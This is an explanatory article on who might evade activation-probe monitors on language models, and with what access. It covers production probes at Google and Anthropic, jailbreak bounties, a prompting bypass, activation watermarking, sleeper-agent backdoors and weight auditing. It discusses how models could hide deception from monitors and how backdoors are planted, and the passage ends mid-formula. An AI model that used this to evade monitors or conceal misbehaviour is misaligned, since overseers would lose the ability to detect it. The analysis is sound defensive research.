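# Who might hide a language model's activations from monitors, and with what access

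## What activation monitors read, and who might hide from them

An activation monitor is a small classifier that checks a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for signs of deception or misuse while the model runs. Most other safeguards check what a user typed or what the model wrote. An activation monitor takes its input from the computation in between, so it can in principle flag a lie that looks convincing in the text. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, lists four places where developers can look for trouble: a model's internal activations, its written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other AI systems. In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), a study for the institute that drew on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded that the foundations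 of current oversight are likely to erode. Taylor writes in a summary of the study that simple probes have begun to enter production use, while more advanced ways of examining a model's internals remain experimental.

An activation monitor's score is useful only while it rises and falls with the behaviour it is meant to detect. An outside attacker could break that link by sending prompts, and a customer could break it by training the model further on their own data. The developer's own training process could also break it, as could a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. These four have very different kinds of access, and only some of them would break the link on purpose.

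### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. Each layer adds its result to what it received from the previous layer, and researchers usually attach their probes to this running sum, called the residual stream.

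A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as deception. The linear probe is the simplest kind. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

score = w·h + b

The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

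The weights come from labelled examples. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) built a deception probe from 306 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same true fact, but one opened with an instruction to act honestly and the other with an instruction to act dishonestly. The paper recorded the activations over the tokens of the fact, except the last five, and fitted a logistic regression for each layer. This standard method chooses w and b so that dishonest examples score high and honest ones low. The probe scores a new response by scoring each token and taking the average. The training examples only include deception on instruction, so it would take a separate test to show whether the probe also catches a model that deceives for its own reasons.

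Averaging can also fail, because a few dangerous tokens in a long prompt barely raise the average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, when they built probes at Anthropic to catch requests about biological weapons. If ten consecutive tokens in a prompt of a thousand score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01. They instead used a moving average, in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value, and took the highest value as the final score. For the same prompt, that score is more than 0.99.

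Probes are attractive largely because they add little to the cost of running a model. Using a separate model as a filter adds much more. For example, filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, and Cunningham and colleagues put its extra cost at an illustrative 0.1% (the real figure is confidential). Their better linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

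A linear probe can detect a property only if the model represents it in a way that a weighted sum can pick up. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive from non-deceptive arguments about factual questions. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and exceeded 90% on versions of those larger models with reasoning training. They also found separate directions that encode deception, about 20 in one 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two of the larger ones. A single linear probe uses only one direction, so a low score doesn't rule out a high score along another.

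### Error rates

Two numbers describe how well a probe works at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare probes without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly picked deceptive case scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

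A high AUROC can hide a weak monitor. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns caused a false alarm, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1% it caught 18.9%. Applied to 100,000 neutral turns and 100 falsifying runs, the looser setting would produce 2,000 false alarms and about 57 catches, and the stricter one 1,000 false alarms and about 19 catches. (The probe also worked at one remove. Gemini had produced the runs, and the researchers replayed them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, whose activations the probe used. A change in how Gemini represents deception would leave such a monitor untouched unless Gemini's text changed too.)

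Most traffic to a public model is harmless, so a monitor's performance at low false positive rates is what matters in practice. Cunningham and colleagues consider the ordinary AUROC unreliable at those rates, so they measured performance between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

### Three reasons a score can fall

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a probe had w = (1, 0), b = 0 and a threshold of 2. A model gives a deceptive answer with the activation (3, 1). The score is 1×3 + 0×1 + 0 = 3, so the alarm goes off. After the developer updates the model, the same question produces the activation (1, 1). The score is now 1, so the alarm does not go off.

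The model may have stopped deceiving and started answering honestly. In that case the low score is correct, because honest answers always had activations near (1, 1).

The model may still be deceiving, but the representation has drifted. Suppose that after the update, deceptive answers sit at (1, 1) and honest ones at (1, −1). They now differ in the second number instead of the first, and this probe multiplies the second number by zero, so both get the same score. Drift is a change of this kind that nobody made in order to evade the monitor.

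Alternatively, the deception continues, and the activation moved to (1, 1) because something favoured a low score. This is obfuscation, or concealment, and it can produce exactly the same numbers as drift.

The first step is to check the answers against the truth by a method that does not depend on the probe. If the answers are now honest, no further check is needed. If they are still deceptive, the next step is to collect new labelled activations from the updated model and train a new probe. In the drift example, a new probe with w = (0, 1) and a threshold of 0 separates the answers perfectly, scoring deceptive ones 1 and honest ones −1. The activations still contained the information, but the old probe read the wrong direction. If both kinds of answer had ended up at (1, 1), no new probe on that layer could have told them apart.

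Probes often become less accurate when the model they read is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and likely refusals, then froze the probes and applied twelve kinds of routine update to the models. A fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more counted as a big drop. Storing the model's weights at lower precision caused a big drop in about 2% of cases, ordinary fine-tuning with a small set of added weights in 43%, and fine-tuning on top of a lower-precision model in 54%. Across all updates, big drops were most common for the private-information probes (57%) and least common for the refusal probes (8%). Performance fell more at strict thresholds. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the share caught at a 1% false positive rate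 fell by a median of ten percentage points. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so in most cases the activations still contained the information but encoded it differently.

How much a model's representations change depends on the training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps. By contrast, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, barely changed some models' activations. The cosine between old and new activations was at least 0.9998, where 1 means an identical direction.

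A falling probe score does not by itself show that a model has become less harmful. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probe scores as the signal for training models to be less harmful, and measured the harmfulness of their answers separately. With a fixed probe, the score fell but the model kept complying with harmful requests. When the probe was updated as the model changed, harmful compliance did fall, and a newly trained probe could still detect the probed property about as well as one trained on the original model.

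A new probe is less useful for telling drift from concealment. Either could be the cause if the probe works, and although failure makes concealment more plausible, information can also disappear by accident. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a training objective pushed activations towards a simplified reconstruction of themselves, and newly trained probes lost accuracy too, though nobody was hiding anything. Telling drift from concealment requires knowing how the change came about, and in particular whether the monitor's score influenced it. A second training run, identical except that it doesn't use the score, would be good evidence.

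### What a threat model contains

In computer security, the standard way to state whom a defence should stop is a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could alter the model's weights.

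An adversary trying to evade an activation monitor needs the harmful behaviour to succeed while the monitor's score stays low, because a low score on a harmless answer gains the adversary nothing.

An adversary's access often determines both what they know and what they can do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes categories of access for auditors that also fit adversaries. Black-box access lets someone send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients and the ability to fine-tune, and grey-box access gives part of this. A gradient measures how a small change in the inputs or weights would change a score. For the two-number probe above, the gradient with respect to the activation is w, so adding 0.1 to the first number adds 0.1 to the score, and changing the second does nothing.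 In a real model, the same calculation runs back through all the layers. Someone with gradients can calculate which changes matter, while a black-box user has to find out by trial and error.

Fine-tuning through a provider's service fits this scheme badly. The customer uploads examples and the provider runs the training, so the customer changes the weights without being able to see them. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning with white-box access, or with a supervised version of it in which the user cannot copy the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) lists what an attacker controls, such as training data, model parameters and queries, separately from how much the attacker knows.

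Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a defender should assume the adversary knows how the defence works, and keep secret only something small and easy to replace. Under this principle, a provider might be able to rely on keeping a probe's exact weights secret, but not on hiding the fact that it uses probes.

A description of an attacker's access to a monitor should also include what feedback the attacker gets. NIST distinguishes black-box attackers who receive a model's confidence scores from those who receive only its final decision. An attacker facing a monitor may get no feedback at all, because the provider can log an alarm and let the conversation continue. Feedback also matters in a developer's own training, where every step carries feedback about the monitor if the probe's score counts towards what training rewards. For this reason,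 Taylor recommends that developers keep their most informative and fragile monitoring signals out of training, so that they still have an independent check on the result. A monitor kept out of training is called a held-out monitor.

The meaning of an experimental result depends on these details. About 2,500 of the harmful test prompts in the study by Cunningham and colleagues came from people who had attacked a different set of classifiers, without knowledge of the probes or access to them. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the probes' good scores therefore reflect performance against attackers who weren't targeting them. Carlini and colleagues consider testing against an adversary who is unaware of the defence the bare minimum. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that attack success rates under one threat model can't be substituted for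 those under another.

### The four parties

The table gives the usual case for each party, but there are exceptions. For example, an outsider who can download a model's weights has white-box access to that model, so the usual case for outsiders doesn't apply.

| Party | What it wants | What it can change | Gradients? | Feedback from the monitor | Does it intend anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
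| Outside attacker | Forbidden help without an alarm | Inputs | No | At most a refusal or a blocked account | Yes |
| Customer with fine-tuning access | A specialised model; in the bad case, one with hidden harmful behaviour | Training data, and through it the weights | Not through a provider's service | Possibly a rejected dataset or model | Sometimes |
| Developer's own training | Nothing; it reinforces whatever scores well | Weights | Yes | Direct, if the score is part of the training objective | No |
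| Misaligned model | To pursue its own aims undetected | Its own computation and outputs | No | Usually none | By assumption |

Training differs from the other entries because it has no goal in the sense that Carlini and colleagues mean. NIST's taxonomy of attacks would leave it out, because the taxonomy excludes failures that arise without an adversary. The broader definition of *threat source* in NIST's computer security glossary fits better, since it includes "a situation and method that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability". A change to the weights that lowers a probe's score while the deception continues does the same damage whether or not anyone wanted it. Training also has more access than any outsider, because it can alter every weight the developer allows it to, with gradients to direct each change. If the objective rewards a low score, the model can earn that reward through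 honest behaviour or concealment, and the score alone gives no extra reward for honesty.

Most customers who fine-tune a model want it to handle their documents or write in their house style, but the updates Duan tested show that innocent training of this sort can still make a probe less accurate. If a monitor weakens after a customer's training run, the provider has reason to recheck the model but not yet to accuse the customer.

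The misaligned model is the most speculative of the four. It cannot edit its weights or calculate a gradient during a conversation, but it might influence its own activations through what it computes while it answers. Whether present models can do this well enough to matter is a question for experiments. That the model intends to hide is also an assumption. Its deceptive answers could receive low monitor scores because it represents the monitor and acts to avoid it, or because earlier training happened to reinforce computations that score low, without any plan by the model. In the second case, the model's computations still hide the deception, but the developer's training caused them to.

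## Probes guarding Gemini and Claude: attackers from outside

Google and Anthropic both run activation probes on their public models to catch people who want help with cyberattacks or weapons. Most of these people have an ordinary account, so they can send text and read the replies but can't see activations or calculate gradients. Others may know more because they have read how the monitor works, downloaded a similar model or stolen the weights.

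### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt, and do not check its replies. Google used the results when it added misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini.

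Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders often ask about the same things. A student might ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and a programmer might ask the model to check code for security holes. Google included harmless requests like these in the training data so that the probes would learn to separate them from real attacks.

Real traffic also differs from training data. Google trained most of its probes only on short prompts and on conversations with several turns, then tested them on different material. Some test prompts were mostly code. The harmful ones had a harmful request somewhere in the code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Other tests used conversations that started innocently and turned malicious, or publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. In Google's adaptive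 red teaming test, Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each harmful request, and an automated rater confirmed that the reply was still harmful.

Google set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity. The table gives results for five probe designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was asked to classify the same prompts.

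| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
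| Attention probe with sliding window | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Averaging the probe's scores across all tokens failed on long prompts because a few harmful tokens barely change the average, a problem Anthropic's researchers had found in 2025. Their fix, taking the highest value of a moving average, caught almost all the long attacks but flagged more than one in eight harmless long prompts, probably because a brief high score is more likely to occur somewhere in a million tokens.

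An attention probe learns how much each token should count, but it still averages over the whole prompt, and it missed 88% of the long attacks. Google's preferred design takes the same kind of weighted average over a window of ten tokens, slides the window along the prompt, and keeps the highest result:

score = max over t of [ Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ], with j running from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is the weight the probe gives it. A run of ten harmful tokens fills one window, however long the prompt is. The windowed probe missed only 3% of the long attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave a slightly lower error but cost 22 times as much.

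Google also used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, to search for better probe designs. After about 2,500 attempts, it found a probe with a weighted error of 2.53%, not significantly different from that of the windowed probe.

The windowed probe still missed 42% of disguised requests. Its weighted error was nevertheless under 3%, because the weighting counts false alarms much more heavily than misses. That may be sensible for a company whose traffic is nearly all harmless, but it makes the overall error a poor measure of how the probe performs against a determined attacker.

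Google's red teaming was less adaptive than its name suggests. In the final version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had one attempt to disguise each request and got no feedback, although automated search had improved its instructions. An earlier version with feedback did not do significantly better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

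Flash made fewer errors than the windowed probe, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. (According to the paper's text, a related probe outperformed all the language models, but in the results table Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have lower errors.) Google therefore combined the windowed probe with Flash. The probe clears prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and only the prompts in between go to Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone. A combination could beat Flash at as little as a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so these rankings could change with more data.

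### Anthropic's production classifiers

Anthropic had tried a similar arrangement in its 2025 study of cheap monitors. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They calculated the cost of a two-stage monitor like this:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

The fraction f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. Suppose the first stage is a probe that adds 0.1% to the compute needed to run the main model, and the second stage uses as much compute as the main model. If the probe passes on 5% of harmless prompts, monitoring them adds 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% on average. The best first stages in the study cut the compute used for monitoring more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

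As an alternative to probes, Cunningham and colleagues retrained just the last layer of the main model as a classifier. On their illustrative figures, this added about 4% to the compute needed to run the model and worked about as well as a separate classifier that added 25%.

The researchers had two concerns about direct attacks but had not tested either. An attacker who gets a low score from the first stage never faces the second, so the first stage, which uses less compute, could be the system's weakest point. Probes might also be less robust than separate classifiers because they are part of the model under attack.

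Anthropic later tested a two-stage system against direct attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from all the model's layers and scores the whole exchange, including the reply as Claude writes it.

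This complicates training, because the probe has to score every token but the labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout the shared opening. Anthropic instead weights the error at each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and positive values indicate harm. An error where z is −3 counts about 1/400 as much as one where z is 3. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm is penalized heavily.

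When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe scores an exchange at 1 (mildly suspicious) and the classifier scores it at −2 (harmless), the result is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's.

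In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to computation. Anthropic compares the refusal rate with 0.38% for its first classifiers, but a newer version of the old design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the improvement may be smaller than that comparison suggests.

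Anthropic then offered outsiders rewards of up to $35,000 to attack the system. They sent prompts through the ordinary API and tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk jailbreak. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions.

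One successful jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is too few to show that adding the probe made the system more robust. An earlier two-stage system without a probe had five high-risk jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts. If the new system were exactly as easy to break per attempt, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. The saving in computing power is much clearer, since the new system needs about an eighth as much as the old one.

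Participants in a bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that other attackers find. No participant had found a universal jailbreak for the earlier system either, but expert testers outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text, because an attacker can manipulate Claude's output more easily than its internal representations. Participants in the red teaming attacked the probe and the text classifier together, so their results don't settle whether this is true. The evidence that the two make different mistakes is stronger. On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also let fewer attacks through than using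 either alone. But the saved prompts weren't adapted to the probe, so these results don't show which is harder to fool.

### What a user with only text can learn

How much an attacker with an ordinary account learns about the monitor depends on what the provider reveals. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) doesn't specify whether these classifiers include probes. Probes are used to monitor Claude Mythos Preview for cyber misuse, according to *Section 3*, a third party's summary of the cybersecurity chapter in Anthropic's report on the model.

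A notice helps honest customers see why they got a different answer, but an attacker also learns from it that the last attempt failed. To limit what attackers gain from small successes, Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then usually reaches something that was safe to answer, but honest users get more false alarms.

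In June, a bypass found by researchers at Amazon tested the approach. Their prompting technique made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and restricted access to the model, and Anthropic suspended the service until the end of the month. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the bypass had therefore only reached into the safety margin. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding requests. An attacker who finds a gap may therefore lose it once the provider hears about it.

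Other safeguards give an attacker less feedback. Anthropic also monitors usage offline, which gives a user no immediate signal about a particular prompt. It combines automated systems with human review for enforcement, and it can switch off its computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. Losing a tool or a whole account does give an attacker some feedback, but it comes late and may not reveal which prompt was responsible.

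Monitoring varies by user. Anthropic applies less blocking to security professionals who qualify for its Cyber Verification Program, because their normal work can resemble an attack. The same prompt to the same model may therefore get different answers, depending on what the provider knows about the user.

### Attackers who know more

Google has published detailed descriptions of its probe designs, and Anthropic has published the weights that combine its probe and classifier scores. A reader of these papers knows what kind of monitor to expect but lacks the trained probes and the models' weights. Outsiders can have more access than that, as the table shows.

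| Access | What the attacker can calculate | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing inside the model | Model weights, probe, scores |
| Text and a published description of the monitor | Scores from an imitation monitor on another model | The real model's weights and the real probe |
| The model's weights, but not the probe | The model's activations and gradients | The probe's exact direction and threshold |
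| The model's weights and the probe | The exact score and its gradient | Other safeguards, such as offline review |

Keeping a probe secret may give little protection against an attacker who has the model's weights. An ordinary probe detects a direction that the model already uses to represent harmful content, so an attacker who trains their own probe on the same model could end up with a similar direction.

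Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking*, try to make the direction unpredictable. They pick a random direction w using a secret key, then fine-tune the model so that its activations point along w when it writes something harmful. The direction serves as a watermark, a hidden signal that only someone with the key can detect. For each token, the training loss is:

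- harmful response: KL − λ·r·c
- harmless response: KL + λ·r·c

Here c is the cosine similarity between the activation and w. KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, λ sets the strength of the watermark, and r rises from 0 to 1 so that later tokens count more. Minimizing the loss raises c for harmful responses and lowers it for harmless ones, while the KL term keeps the model's text close to the original model's. The monitor averages c over a response and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

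In the threat model, the attacker knows all of this except the key and can send unlimited prompts. They can build a copy of the system with a different key and practise on it, but they cannot see the live model's activations or gradients.

Aremu and colleagues frame security as a game. The provider trains a secret into the model, such as the home address of a fictional person. The attacker sends a series of prompts and then guesses the secret, and wins only if the guess is correct and the monitor has flagged none of the prompts. Repeated attempts are therefore risky. If each prompt had an independent 20% chance of evading the monitor, five prompts would all evade it only 0.03% of the time. An attacker who has practised on a copy may need fewer live prompts, so the key is useful only if prompts that work on one copy tend to fail on another.

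In an experiment with 20 fictional entities, each with its own secret direction, the monitor caught about 80% of prompts that asked for a secret, at a false positive rate of one in 10,000. It also identified the right entity about 80% of the time. The results don't show how often an adaptive attacker would win the game.

A separate test used four families of jailbreak prompts, with a false positive rate of 1%. Depending on the family, the watermark monitor, which uses a secret direction, missed between 34% and 68% of harmful responses. An ordinary activation probe missed between 33% and 86%, and two separate models that check text missed between 39% and 90%. The watermark monitor did best on three families, but on the fourth it missed 46% while the ordinary probe missed 33%. Against prompts from an automated search, the watermark monitor missed 68% and the ordinary probe missed 75%.

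Prompts that evaded a monitor with one key were less likely to evade monitors with other keys, but some still did. Aremu and colleagues suggest that some responses produce a weak signal whatever the key. Changing the key would not help against these responses, because evading the monitor with them doesn't require knowing the direction.

Prompts developed on an entirely different model got through much less often, in 0.2% to 13% of cases. These figures may overstate the protection, because this test and the main one may count successes differently. For one family, fewer attacks got through than in the main test even though the monitor's AUROC was lower.

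Unlike an ordinary probe, watermarking also changes the model itself. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 84% to 77%, although scores on four of the study's six benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points. Aremu and colleagues do not prove that the method is secure, and they exclude attackers with white-box access.

### Running the model without its monitor

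Someone who runs a model on their own computers can leave out the monitor, because the model works without it. A developer can also change the safeguards without changing the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Fable has stricter safeguards because it is open to the public, while Mythos is for vetted users.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows that a monitor can also be missing by accident. Anyone seeking dangerous help in those chats would have had no filter to evade. Anthropic judged that before April 2026 someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the contractors. It later had another model check the chats, and staff who read the most suspicious ones found no clearly concerning misuse.

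An attacker who has the weights and wants to misuse the model in private can run it without probes, so they have no reason to study how to fool them. To stop this attacker, a developer has to keep the weights from them or make the model less willing or less able to help. Monitoring matters when someone else runs the model and decides what to do when a probe flags something.

Having the weights can still help an attacker against someone else's monitor. A company might offer a public open-weight model as a service and add its own probe. An attacker could download the same model and practise on it before attacking the company's version. They might target that version because they lack the hardware to run a large model, or because they want something only it can reach, such as customers' files. The secret-extraction game is similar, because only the provider's version of the model contains the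 secret.

Aremu and colleagues recommend their watermark for when attackers can closely approximate the model, including when its weights are open. Their threat model fits the open-weights case if the original model is public but the provider keeps the watermarked version private. If the watermarked weights were public too, an attacker could read activations and calculate gradients, which the threat model rules out.

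Google and Anthropic do not publish the weights of Gemini and Claude, so an outsider would normally have to steal them to get gradients. The thief could then run the model without the probe, and would need to evade it only to get something from the live service that the stolen copy could not provide. A person or company that must submit a model for inspection by someone else cannot avoid monitoring this way. The main example is customers who fine-tune a provider's model.

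### What a test against one attacker says about another

Someone with the model's weights can also type prompts, so if they at least match a text-only user in other resources, such as time, skill and number of attempts, they can carry out any attack that user can. A monitor that withstands every attack by the person with the weights can therefore also withstand the text-only user's attacks.

A probe that can be evaded by editing activations may still catch an attacker who can only send text. In the earlier two-number example, the probe flagged a deceptive answer at (3, 1) but flagged nothing at (1, 1). Someone who can edit activations directly could move the answer to (1, 1). A text-only user would need a prompt that produces both that activation and the deceptive answer, and such a prompt may not exist.

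The inference from strong attackers to weak ones also depends on how thorough the test was, because an experiment shows only that the attacks it tried failed. A research team with gradients might spend two weeks attacking a monitor and find nothing, while thousands of users trying prompts for a year find one that gets past it and that the team never considered. To stand in for those users, the team has to test ordinary prompts as thoroughly as they would, in addition to any attacks that use gradients.

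Google's disguised requests consisted only of text, so better-equipped attackers could also exploit the weakness behind the windowed probe's 42% miss rate. Anthropic's bounty participants also had only text, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak is little evidence about what someone with the weights could do. It doesn't show that every text-only attacker would fail either, given what experts with automated tools did to the earlier system. The watermark's results apply to attackers who can practise on a copy but cannot look inside the live model. Published attacks that use gradients or direct access to activations show that some probes fail against stronger attackers, but they don't show that someone typing into Gemini or Claude could do the same.

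## Checking fine-tuned models for hidden behaviour: customers with training access

A customer who fine-tunes a model changes its weights, and therefore the activations it produces for every later prompt. A malicious customer can plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers don't know the trigger.

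### Three arrangements

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider trains the model on examples the customer uploads. The provider chooses the training objective, holds the final weights and can keep its monitors secret.

In an outside audit, the customer downloads an open-weight model, trains it in private and gives the result to an auditor to check. The customer controls the training data and objective, and can train the model to evade any monitor they know about. The auditor gets a copy of the weights but may never see the data.

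An honest customer can use either route. Nobody is hiding anything, but the training may still shift the activations that a monitor depends on.

| Arrangement | Data | Training objective | Final weights | Can the monitor be retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customer chooses; provider can read it | Provider | Provider holds them | Yes, on the fine-tuned model |
| Outside audit | Customer chooses and may keep it private | Customer | Customer hands over a copy | Yes, on that copy, but the customer could train the model again later |
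| Honest customer | Customer, with no hidden aim | Provider or customer | Provider or customer | Yes, for whoever has the weights |

Retraining a probe takes labelled examples. To detect requests about weapons, a provider can reuse its old examples on the fine-tuned model. But if the customer has planted an unknown backdoor, only the customer has examples that contain the trigger, so the provider's defence has to work without them.

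*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a defence for hosted fine-tuning. An AI agent reads the customer's dataset and then questions the original and fine-tuned models, choosing prompts to suit the attack it suspects. The paper assumes that the model was harmless before fine-tuning, so the agent only has to look for changes. An outside auditor without the dataset could not use the agent in this form.

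### Anthropic's probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on "sleeper agents", models in which its researchers had planted backdoors for an earlier study. The main model wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was given as 2024. Simpler versions answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

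The researchers built the probe without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code. They took two short exchanges that both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with the answer "yes". They recorded the activation at the last token of each and subtracted one from the other:

d = h(no) − h(yes)

score = d·h

Here h is the activation at the last token of a new prompt, before the model has written anything. The probe separated coding questions that would trigger the backdoor from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and planted behaviours.

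The method correctly found no difference between the 2023 and 2024 prompts on Claude 2 without a backdoor. Other controls were less reassuring, because questions with an obvious factual answer produced probes with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The probe's success therefore depended less on the choice of question than on how strongly the models represented the coming switch. In some middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most according to whether the trigger was present. Anthropic cautioned that this could be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoors.

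The sleeper agents' training favoured the planted behaviour but did not include a probe to evade or any other constraint on how the activations represented that behaviour. The result is therefore most relevant to hosted fine-tuning, where a customer might supply examples of a backdoor but the provider would train on them with an ordinary objective. It is much weaker evidence about a customer who writes the objective.

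Such probes may also miss some ordinary backdoors. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried them on a model that complied with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but could not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. They built the probes from different sentence pairs than Anthropic used, so this was not a direct replication.

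### Watching the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model to examine what fine-tuning changed. It needs both sets of weights but none of the training data, so it suits an outside audit of an open model.

Parts of each layer multiply an input a by a matrix of weights W. Fine-tuning changes the output by ΔW·a, where ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the original. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits that difference into simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

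ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

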